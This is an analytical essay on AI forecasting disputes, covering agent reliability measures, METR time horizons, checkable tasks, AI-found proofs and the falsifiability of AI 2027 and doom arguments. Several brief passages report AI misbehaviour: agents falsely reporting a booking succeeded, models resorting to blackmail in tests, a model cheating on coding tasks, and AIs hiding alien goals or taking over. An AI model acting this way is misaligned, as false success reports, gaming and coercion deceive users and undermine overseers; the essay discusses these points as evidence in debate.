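Correlated errors make an agent more dependable on the tasks it can do, but they make retrying less useful on the tasks it can't. A company that knew in advance which tasks GPT-5 always completed could give it those tasks, even though its average success rate was only 50%. If the company couldn't tell which tasks those were, it would have to check all of GPT-5's work.

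### Two years of reliability measurements

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed their approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They asked whether an agent behaves the same way each time (consistency), handles small changes in its instructions and surroundings (robustness), can predict when it is likely to fail (predictability) and avoids serious harm when it fails (safety). They divided these qualities into twelve measures. Their overall score averages the first three and leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

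One measure, outcome consistency, is the average over all tasks of:

(2p − 1)²

Here *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. With five attempts, an agent scores 1 on the task if all five succeed, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do.

The researchers, including Narayanan, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, the benchmark of assistant tasks, and τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made the agents' tools fail 20% of the time.

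Over two years, reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They coped well with broken tools but were still sensitive to rewording. Newer models gave more accurate estimates of their overall chance of success, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. They broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation.

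These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view and explain why programmers could adopt AI widely before it was dependable. A programmer reviews the code before using it, but when an agent answers customers directly, nobody catches its errors. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent with a 90% success rate may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own.

However, the consistency measure can hide progress that users would value. An agent that fails a task five times out of five scores a perfect 1 for consistency. If a better model succeeds four times out of five, its score drops to 0.36. The number of tasks people can safely hand over may therefore have grown faster than the overall score suggests. The test also covered only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and only 26 airline tasks. The researchers had dropped the other 24 because they contained errors, and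 most agents looked more predictable without them.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons are the most widely cited measure of success on long tasks. They usually refer to a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept. To estimate them, METR runs an agent on many tasks and fits a curve that relates success to the time a skilled human needs. In simplified form:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

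Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures imply that *β* is about 0.81, which allows a rough estimate of the horizon at other success rates.

The last two columns of the table show how long the horizon at each success rate would take to reach 2 hours 17 minutes, assuming that the curve keeps its shape and horizons double at a steady rate.

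| Success rate | GPT-5's horizon | Delay if horizons double every 7 months | Delay if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | None | None |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 17 months | 9 months |
| 90% | About 9 minutes | 27 months | 14 months |
| 99% | About half a minute | 57 months | 29 months |

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But it expects horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%. If METR is right, poor reliability delays automation by a few years at most on tasks like the ones it tests. The work of Rabanser and colleagues is a reason to doubt that the trends will stay similar.

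Forecasters argued over the 80% figure almost immediately. A commenter replying to tdo noted that the accelerating trend in *AI 2027* implied an 80% horizon of about four hours by the end of 2025, nearly ten times GPT-5's, and doubted that any model would come close that year. The doubt was reasonable, since the longest measured 50% horizon at the start of 2026 was about five hours, little more than twice GPT-5's (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

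Progress then sped up. Cotra had forecast in January that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026. Weeks later METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and she decided her forecast was much too low. But METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the model, so the estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Cotra's January forecast was therefore close after all, although METR had since changed the tasks. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR tested.

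The growth rate of the time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

Equal doublings of the time horizon may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Models could therefore move from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive and the recent growth more impressive.

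According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". But METR warns that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs. The human times come from people new to each project, who work more slowly than experienced employees would. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

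Data from inside AI companies show how much this can matter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for September with the companies' own figures for work that employees gave to agents. At an 80% success rate, Naam's estimate was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts those horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

Part of this gap comes from Naam's estimate, which converts scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index into time horizons. METR's result of up to 27 hours was for a 50% success rate. If the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons still applied, the 80% horizon would be about 5 hours, or 25 times OpenAI's figure. Naam also discusses the objection that some requests from employees may be impossible for anyone. If a fifth of them were, no agent could reach 80%. But the gap is probably too large for these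 problems to explain all of it.

### The flight to Paris

Booking a flight is easier than most tasks in METR's tests, and the result is easy to check. The forecast in Asterisk that AI might still not book flights reliably at the end of 2029 is therefore about rare, bizarre failures. A human travel agent might choose a flight at an inconvenient hour but wouldn't send a customer to London by mistake. The signatories thought an AI might get lost on the airline's website, fail to book anything and then report that it had succeeded.

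They disagreed about how long such failures will last. The *AI 2027* writers thought developers would plausibly fix them by 2030 and probably by 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer. Reliable booking on ordinary websites by 2030 would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, and regular failures in 2036 would count against the other.

Current evidence on such errands is indirect. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent works for the airline and has direct access to the booking system, so it never has to use a website. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, up from 65.7% for an earlier model. If that score is a success rate and errors are independent, the model would complete eight such tasks in a row about 8% of the time. The same model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics.

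People find the mathematics far harder, so human difficulty is a poor guide to what AI can do. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined fields outside software, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons for tasks that involved looking at a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models saw the screen poorly. If that ratio still held, a software horizon of 27 hours would correspond to 16 to 40 minutes of computer use. The ratio may well have shrunk, since developers have worked hard on computer use.

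### Why cheap checking matters so much

A cheap and dependable check can make an unreliable system useful. Suppose a system finds a valid proof in only one attempt out of a thousand. If it makes 5,000 independent attempts, and a computer can recognize a valid proof, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%

Nobody sees the thousands of failed attempts. The method of trying many times and keeping what succeeds wouldn't work for booking flights, even though a ticket is easy to check, because each wrong booking costs money. It also wouldn't work for writing a business strategy, because the company might wait years to learn which of 5,000 drafts was good.

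How much human work an agent saves also depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a person needs three hours to do a task, always checks the agent's version, and redoes the whole task if the agent has failed. The person's average time is then the checking time plus the failure rate times three hours.

| Agent's success rate | Human time if checking takes 30 minutes | Human time if checking takes 2 hours |
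|---|---|---|
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 80% | 1.1 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 99% | 0.5 hours | 2.0 hours |

When checking is slow, using the agent that succeeds 46% of the time lengthens the time the work takes, and using the one that succeeds 99% of the time shortens it by only a third. People save more time when they trust the agent enough to stop checking, which requires a high success rate and failures they can tolerate.

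Being able to check answers also matters during training. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt tasks and reward it for success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can score the answers. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses what to study next.

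### The proofs of late 2026

One result concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The aim is to find values that satisfy every condition. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, cleverer methods could reduce the exponent, but the number of steps would still grow exponentially, to at least 2^(δn) for some fixed δ greater than zero.

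In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*. OpenAI released a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. One of its internal Claude models had found the core algorithm without human input ten days before OpenAI's release.

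In November, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. It was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

These results rule out the crudest argument from reliability. If an AI made uncorrected errors in 1% of steps, a proof of 1,000 steps would be sound about 0.004% of the time. The systems must make far fewer errors than that, or catch nearly all of them. But like the unit distance proof, these results give little information about how often the systems fail.

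These proofs fit the second explanation better, since a proof is about as checkable as intellectual work can be. But a proof checker only accepts or rejects a finished argument. It doesn't show which of countless ideas to pursue, and for these problems the experts' ideas had failed for decades. Either the systems have something like good judgment about mathematical ideas, or they can search so widely that they need less of it. Both are hard for capability sceptics to accept, and both fit poorly with the joint forecast that AI would not independently discover new science by early 2029.

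Such results are weaker evidence of other abilities in AI than in a person, though people often conclude from them that AI can do their jobs. Someone able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could probably learn to handle insurance claims, but AI's abilities don't go together in the same way, as GPT-6 Astra's scores show. The proofs are better evidence of what AI can do in AI research, where much of the work is finding faster algorithms and measuring whether they work.

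AI research is also the first work that AI has to do well in the *AI 2027* scenario, so weak performance on insurance claims in 2026 isn't a serious problem for the scenario. METR's report on Anthropic led Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, to expect full automation of AI research much sooner. But he became only moderately more confident that an explosion of capability would follow, since a shortage of computing power could still slow it.

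### A growing chasm

Kapoor and colleagues dispute that success on checkable tasks shows AI can do research as a whole. They point out that most tests of recursive self-improvement use tasks where success is easy to verify. They describe a "growing chasm" between such tasks and the open-ended work these tests leave out, such as the agents' research papers that expert reviewers rejected.

METR's November results support the claim that there is a gap. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised.

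The results show less clearly whether the gap is growing. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons on checkable tasks grow about tenfold in a year. There is no common scale for comparing a tenfold rise in task length with a move from one grade to another. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's report, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

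Checkability also can't explain every failure. The OpenAI agents that Udinmwen describes completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). Yet code is the usual example of work that a computer can check. The inference tasks may have depended on unwritten knowledge of OpenAI's systems, which would be a limit other than checkability.

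### What the two explanations rule out

Both explanations predate the proofs. In November 2025, the signatories of the joint statement described the long tail of errors and expected AI to be useful where a person can reasonably verify the work. Three months earlier, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the arguments for very fast progress applied especially to programming tasks that are easy to verify. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, written before the autumn's results, cautioned that progress might not have sped up as much on tasks where correctness is harder to verify. Kapoor and colleagues wrote of a growing chasm on 10 November 2026, two weeks after OpenAI released its refutation, so that phrase doesn't count as a prediction of it.

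Both explanations also have direct evidence beyond the absence of mass replacement. In repeated trials, agents fail at tasks they have already solved, and METR's staff and the expert reviewers found their open-ended work inadequate. The evidence is weaker on how much each explanation contributes to the absence of mass replacement. An agent that succeeds half the time would leave most people in work even if companies adopted new tools instantly, so it is hard to separate the effect of reliability from that of slow adoption.

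If reliability is the main obstacle, AI should replace people first where mistakes do little harm or are easy to reverse, and replacement should spread as agents succeed every time on more tasks. If agents became as dependable as employees at processing invoices and companies still kept all the invoice clerks for years, something other than reliability would be preventing replacement.

The claim that AI excels only where answers are checkable rules out expert-level work on open-ended tasks. It would fail if reviewers who didn't know who had written the papers accepted agents' research as often as that of human experts. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test regularly with better models and scaffolds, so their own results could refute their claim. The milder claim that progress is slower on open-ended tasks rules out much less, and it is consistent with METR's finding that models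 are improving on them.

Sceptics could also stretch the word "verifiable" until the explanation fits any result. Whenever AI succeeds at a task, somebody must have judged that it succeeded, so a sceptic can always call the task verifiable afterwards. To prevent this, people could classify tasks before testing AI on them, according to who can check the result and how long checking takes. A computer can check a Lean proof without help, specialists may need weeks to review a research paper, and it may take years to tell whether a research programme was worthwhile. If AI began to do well on tasks that only experts can judge, over several weeks, the limit would have moved, and nobody could hide this by reclassifying the tasks.

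Both sides also have to treat failures consistently. A sceptic who demands 99% success from AI should ask how often people achieve it. Humans failed at some of METR's tasks too, and when ErnestScribbler accounted for those failures, the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. A believer who cites a horizon of 27 hours should mention that the model fails at half of the tasks of that length. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that a poor grade for designing tests is evidence of a chasm. If so, a better grade a year later is evidence that AI has begun to cross it.

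## When repeated adjustments make a view untestable

A forecaster can explain away one surprise after another, each time with a sensible argument, and end up with a view that no evidence could change. To detect this, readers need a record over several years of what the forecaster predicted, what they said when a prediction failed, and whether they then made a new prediction that could fail.

### How experts defend failed forecasts

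The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting predictions from people whose job was to comment on politics and economics, and he studied how they reacted when they were wrong. The investment research firm CXO Advisory lists three of their defences in its summary of his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005): that only their timing was off, that the event had nearly happened, or that they had been unlucky. Tetlock also found experts who said that the conditions for their forecast never arose, or that they had made the right mistake because the opposite one would have been worse.

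All five are easy to imagine in arguments about AI. The examples in the table are invented.

| Defence | How an AI forecaster might use it |
|---|---|
| Only the timing was off | "AI will automate AI research, but in 2031 instead of 2027" |
| Almost right | "The company was one good idea away from doing it" |
| Bad luck | "I gave this a 4% chance, and such things sometimes happen" |
| The conditions never arose | "My forecast assumed that nobody would slow AI down" |
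| The right mistake | "It was better to warn too early than too late" |

Any of these can be true. In 1995 Quebec's voters rejected independence by about one percentage point, so an expert who had predicted a vote to leave Canada really was almost right.

Experts' use of these defences shows bias. In *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, Tetlock (1998) found that experts readily agreed that history had nearly gone another way when this rescued one of their forecasts, but rejected similar claims that threatened their theory of the past. Experts who strongly preferred simplicity and definite answers did both more than others.

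Tetlock's book divides experts into hedgehogs, who explain most events by one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many. According to CXO Advisory's summary, foxes work harder to take in conflicting ideas and the best forecasters tend to be moderate foxes, but the media prefer hedgehogs because they are more decisive. Both camps in the AI debate are known for a big idea, so readers have some reason to watch for these defences on either side. But Tetlock studied political experts, so his findings can't show that a particular AI forecaster is biased.

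### How *AI 2027* has done so far

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer of *AI 2027*, had already made predictions about AI in a 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but think it mostly got the social effects wrong, which Kokotajlo has conceded.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project scored its scenario's predictions for 2025 by how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. A score of 50% would mean half as fast. The overall score on measurable predictions was about 65%, and the team judged most of the other predictions to be on pace.

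| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% depends on how the team averaged. Counting all fifteen measurable predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. But seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, so the team averaged by category and used the lower result as its main figure. Progress on coding time horizons was at 104% of the forecast pace measured against the team's forecasting model, and 66% measured against the graph they originally published, which contained an error.

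In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the overall score to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise may come from the team dropping older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores on which the scenario had done badly. Their biggest error was about public attention to AI. A survey showed no increase, and the team wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure. The scenario had also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and the team accepted that this had probably not happened. Dropping old misses and doubting a measure after an unwelcome result can both protect a view from contrary evidence, though the team disclosed that they had done both.

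The most important number in the scenario is uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research, because the whole loop depends on it. The team said they had overestimated uplift in early 2025 because they published *AI 2027* before METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. They estimated that uplift at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally believed it was at the beginning of the year.

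Newman's blog Second Thoughts interpreted a figure of 17% from this part of the grading as meaning that uplift was 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the scenario's writers replied that the figure described the pace of progress, which was "17% slower than we predicted". Taken literally, that is 83% of the forecast pace.

The rest of the grading suggests that the writer meant 17% *of* the forecast pace. The grading came about ten months after the scenario's publication. At 83% of the forecast pace, uplift would have reached the level the scenario predicted for a little over eight months after the start. At 17%, it would have reached the level predicted for less than two months after the start. The 17% reading fits much better, since the team thought uplift had only just reached their original starting level by the end of 2025. If so, uplift, which matters most to their argument,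 was far behind their forecast.

### When a later date is learning

In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* about the difference between their most likely year and their later medians. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had drawn the same distinction when the scenario came out, so it was not an excuse invented after a missed forecast, though a reader who saw only the note might take it for one.

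Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, then 15%, 12%, 10%, 8%, 7% and 6% in the next six years, and a 22% chance of happening later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030. A rival gives the event a 1% chance each year, and an onlooker starts out equally confident in both forecasters.

| If the event has not happened by the end of | The forecaster's median becomes | The onlooker's confidence in the forecaster falls to |
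|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2031 | 45% |
| 2028 | 2032 | 40% |
| 2029 | 2033 | 35% |

A forecaster's median date for an event can slip by a year every year even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind about anything, so a slipping date doesn't prove evasion. But each year that passes without the event should lower the forecaster's credibility a little, because the rival thought such a year more likely. Evasion starts when the forecaster responds to each such year by replacing the old probabilities with ones that put the event later, and asks people to judge only the new ones.

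The real revisions were larger than this and went in both directions. Those in the table come from Asterisk, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Lifland and colleagues. Each row covers a different milestone, so dates can be compared only within a row. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for software engineering.

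| Period | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 to 2030 | 2031 to 2035 |
| January to April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | Early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| August to November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 to probably 2027 | Later than Kokotajlo's to probably 2027 |

The 2025 delays were too long to be explained by the passing of time. The team attributed them to events and to improvements in their forecasting model. In April 2026 they changed the dates again, this time to earlier ones, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed.

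Kokotajlo also changed an assumption that is much harder to check. His forecast depends on how long a coding task AI must be able to complete 80% of the time before it counts as an automated coder. He cut this from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, as he then estimated, the cut alone brings the date forward by:

log₂(3) × 4 months ≈ 6 months

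The new figure may well be better than the old one. But nobody has data on what the requirement should be, so a forecaster could adjust it to fit almost any unexpected result. The team seem to have seen this problem, and in August they started to rely more on estimates of uplift, where the level an automated coder requires is less uncertain. They also admitted that they might have unintentionally chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views.

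The largest surprise came in November, when METR's report on Anthropic led the team to estimate that AI was speeding up progress there to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. That estimate put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on the measure where it had been furthest behind in February. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November.

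The team could have blamed bad luck, since events with a 4% chance do happen. Instead, they wrote that their model had been wrong and listed possible reasons, though they couldn't settle on one. Admitting an error is easier when it makes your main idea look stronger, but in February they had also admitted errors that made theirs look weaker. They have mostly learned from their errors about dates.

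However, outsiders can't check the evidence behind the largest revision. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and removed the evidence METR found most useful, in the month the company was due to go public. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the low end, with AI responsible for 80% of the acceleration, AI would have sped up the pace by only about a quarter.

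Other people changed their forecasts too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030 and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics. To the extent that the people who changed their forecasts were all reacting to METR's report, their agreement is only one piece of evidence.

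The revisions all changed when AI would automate AI research, not whether automation would set off the loop, so none of them put the core claim at risk. The team's forecasts since August also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This reasonably separates a forecast about technology from one about politics. But governments and companies will probably slow AI down a little, so unless the team say how much slowing would break the assumption, they can always explain a failed forecast by saying that its conditions never arose.

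The core claim is testable. It would be false if an AI company completely automated its research and progress then continued at the old rate for several years, with nobody holding it back. The team now expect automation in 2027, so that test could begin soon.

### What the normal-technology view rules out

Narayanan and Kapoor have revised fewer dates because they have given fewer. In September 2025 they advised that neither GPT-5's disappointing launch nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's mind. That advice was reasonable on its own, though it sounds like a refusal to learn. If their view of how society adopts technology over decades is right, a good launch is about as likely as a bad one, so neither is strong evidence for or against it. The advice would be a problem only if no series of launches, however long, could count as evidence.

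In the same guide they wrote that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological" and that they were making "a very weak claim". They describe its core as the idea that AI affects society, for good or harm, when people deploy it, not when a company develops it, so people have many opportunities to influence what happens.

A claim this weak is easy to defend because it rules out little. *AI 2027* is consistent with it, since the AIs in the scenario change the world by running companies, building robots and advising governments, which are all forms of deployment. The original essay's claim that transformative effects will take decades is far stronger and doesn't follow from the weak one, because accepting that deployment matters gives no reason to expect it to be slow.

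They have also qualified the view. The 2025 guide applied it even to "hypothetical developments such as self-improvement in AI capabilities". In a conference talk the following July, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. The two had already made a similar concession in 2025, so this is less of a retreat than it looks. In the same talk, Narayanan argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

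Still, *AI 2027* predicts such a discontinuity, and its writers agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI is near. A framework that applies only until the discontinuity doesn't contradict their view. The remaining dispute is over how likely the discontinuity is, and Narayanan and Kapoor have not given a probability.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of a runaway loop in AI software within three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. If we use 15% and 50%, someone who starts with equal confidence in the two men's views should end up with 77% confidence in Kokotajlo's if the loop happens in that time and 37% if it doesn't. Nobody can do this calculation for a view that holds "unless and until" something happens.

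Narayanan made a riskier prediction in his note on Anthropic's automation chart. He expects no discontinuity even if AI does 100% of the tasks in most office jobs, because people will still do the work that falls between tasks and that nobody can specify. He cites software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet those companies release software only moderately faster than before and still need engineers.

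If companies automated every task in insurance or accounting and then dismissed most of their staff within two years, this prediction would fail. It would become untestable if "the work between tasks" came to mean whatever work people were still doing.

The joint statement in Asterisk contains the clearest test of a view. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful", which sets a deadline of about November 2035. They left themselves some room to dispute the result, because strong AGI is a demanding standard and they think whether a system qualifies depends partly on its surroundings. But if AI were doing almost all jobs by 2035, few people would accept a dispute over the definition as a defence.

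### Forecasts about prediction and persuasion

In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also made two predictions that could fail much sooner. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, they predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think these outcomes depend so heavily on chance that skilled people already predict or influence them about as well as anything could.

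AI has caught up quickly at forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that on the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of professionals beat a team of the best bots in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and by a wider margin at the end than at the start. But by the spring of 2026, an AI system came third in the site's seasonal tournament, with people in the first two places.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. One system ranked slightly above them on questions from prediction markets.

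There are two good reasons to be careful with that result. First, the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has since estimated how they would have done. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the AI systems are being compared with human forecasts from a single point in time. Second, on market questions, forecasters can see the current market price. *The copier line* found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than that price, and that none demonstrably did better. A system could therefore rank high largely by copying the market.

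Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than people. Their forecast has not failed, since AI is so far about level with people. But an AI on its way past human ability would also be at that level at some point. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* predicts that the next year or two will show whether AI levels off near human ability or keeps improving.

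The trend gives a rough idea of the difference to look for. Astral Codex Ten estimated that in July 2026 the best AI systems scored about 31 points on Metaculus's scale, compared with 36 for the top professionals, and that AI was gaining 0.9 points a month. If that continued, AI would catch up around the start of 2027 and lead by about 17 points in July 2028. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the lead then should be close to zero.

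Their wording could still make the result unclear, because the forecast applies "especially" to teams of people who use simple automated tools. If an AI forecaster counts as a simple tool, a human team can always match the AI by copying its forecasts.

The persuasion forecast is harder to score because it has no clear outcome, like an election result, to check it against. An experiment could give people money that they keep if they stick to a certain choice, then randomly assign an AI or a trained salesperson to talk them out of it. But people have less at stake with small sums in a laboratory than with their savings or vote, and researchers can't ethically try to sway those decisions. Both sides could therefore reasonably dispute what a laboratory result meant.

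### The joint forecast about scientific discovery

Both camps signed the forecast that AI would not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. In October 2026, an internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm without human input. If mathematics and theoretical computer science count as science, the forecast failed more than two years before that date.

The joint statement doesn't define "science" or "independently", so the signatories could object that science means experiments on the physical world, or that a system isn't independent if people choose its problems. Either objection would have been fair in 2025. If they make it now, they are defending the forecast that AI won't choose its own questions and run its own experiments by 2029, which is much safer than the forecast most readers would have understood.

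Even a forecaster who wants to be strict can find this difficult. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she had decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but when she scored it in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed. She publicly reviewed all ten of her forecasts five months before they were due.

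If the joint forecast has failed, the failure counts against one camp more than the other, even though both signed it. Suppose the *AI 2027* writers, who barely agreed to the forecast, would have given it a 40% chance of failing, and Narayanan and Kapoor 10%. The failure then favours *AI 2027* by four to one.

A less noticed part of the statement is also being challenged. The signatories expected that automating parts of AI research would speed up the whole "but not dramatically so", because other parts would become bottlenecks. METR estimates a twofold speedup at Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues consider dramatic enough to call for an urgent pause or slowdown. Kapoor and colleagues have responded by starting a research organization that will test claims about recursive self-improvement to get early warning of AI's effects.

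Both responses leave the core claims unchanged, but each takes a step towards testing them. The *AI 2027* team has moved its forecast to a date so close that it could be visibly wrong within about a year. Kapoor and colleagues are looking for evidence that could refute their own view, although they haven't yet said what result would do so.

### Is the case for AI doom unfalsifiable?

The charge of untestability comes up most often in a related dispute about whether AI will kill everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that it will. They think AIs trained with anything like today's methods will end up with goals alien to ours and, once powerful enough, will wipe people out as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

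*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects that this theory makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none about earlier systems. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting against them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because companies train their models to behave that way. The paper compares this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. The suspicion is consistent with everything the coworker has done, but nothing supports it.

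Barnett and colleagues also say that Yudkowsky and Soares never predicted that AI this capable would be so easy to make friendly, and that the pair claimed afterwards that their theory had always allowed for it. Barnett and colleagues have a stake in the argument, since they wrote for Mechanize, a company they founded to automate work.

A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that an observation helps us choose between two theories only if it is more likely under one than the other. We would expect friendly chatbots if AI is friendly, but also if AI has alien goals and is too weak to gain anything by showing them. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so friendly chatbots are poor evidence for optimism as well. Nobody has tested the claim that superintelligence will be friendly either.

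This reply is right about ordinary conversations, but a defender who uses it must treat bad behaviour the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour as support for their theory, including models resorting to blackmail in tests and a model regularly cheating on coding tasks. A defender can count misbehaviour in a test as support only if good behaviour in the same test would count against the theory.

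Suppose a model has a 20% chance of blackmailing someone in each run of a test if its goals are alien, and a 10% chance if they are roughly human. One case of blackmail doubles the odds that its goals are alien. A clean run, with no blackmail, multiplies those odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.89, so about six clean runs cancel one case of blackmail. People who publicize the blackmail and ignore the clean runs will become more and more convinced that the model's goals are alien, whether or not they are.

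Barnett and colleagues are not quite consistent either. They argue that friendly AI is the opposite of what the theory would most naturally predict, but also that the theory predicts nothing about present systems. It would be more accurate to say that the theory on its own suggests present systems would be unfriendly, and that its defenders cancel this implication by assuming that weak AIs hide their goals.

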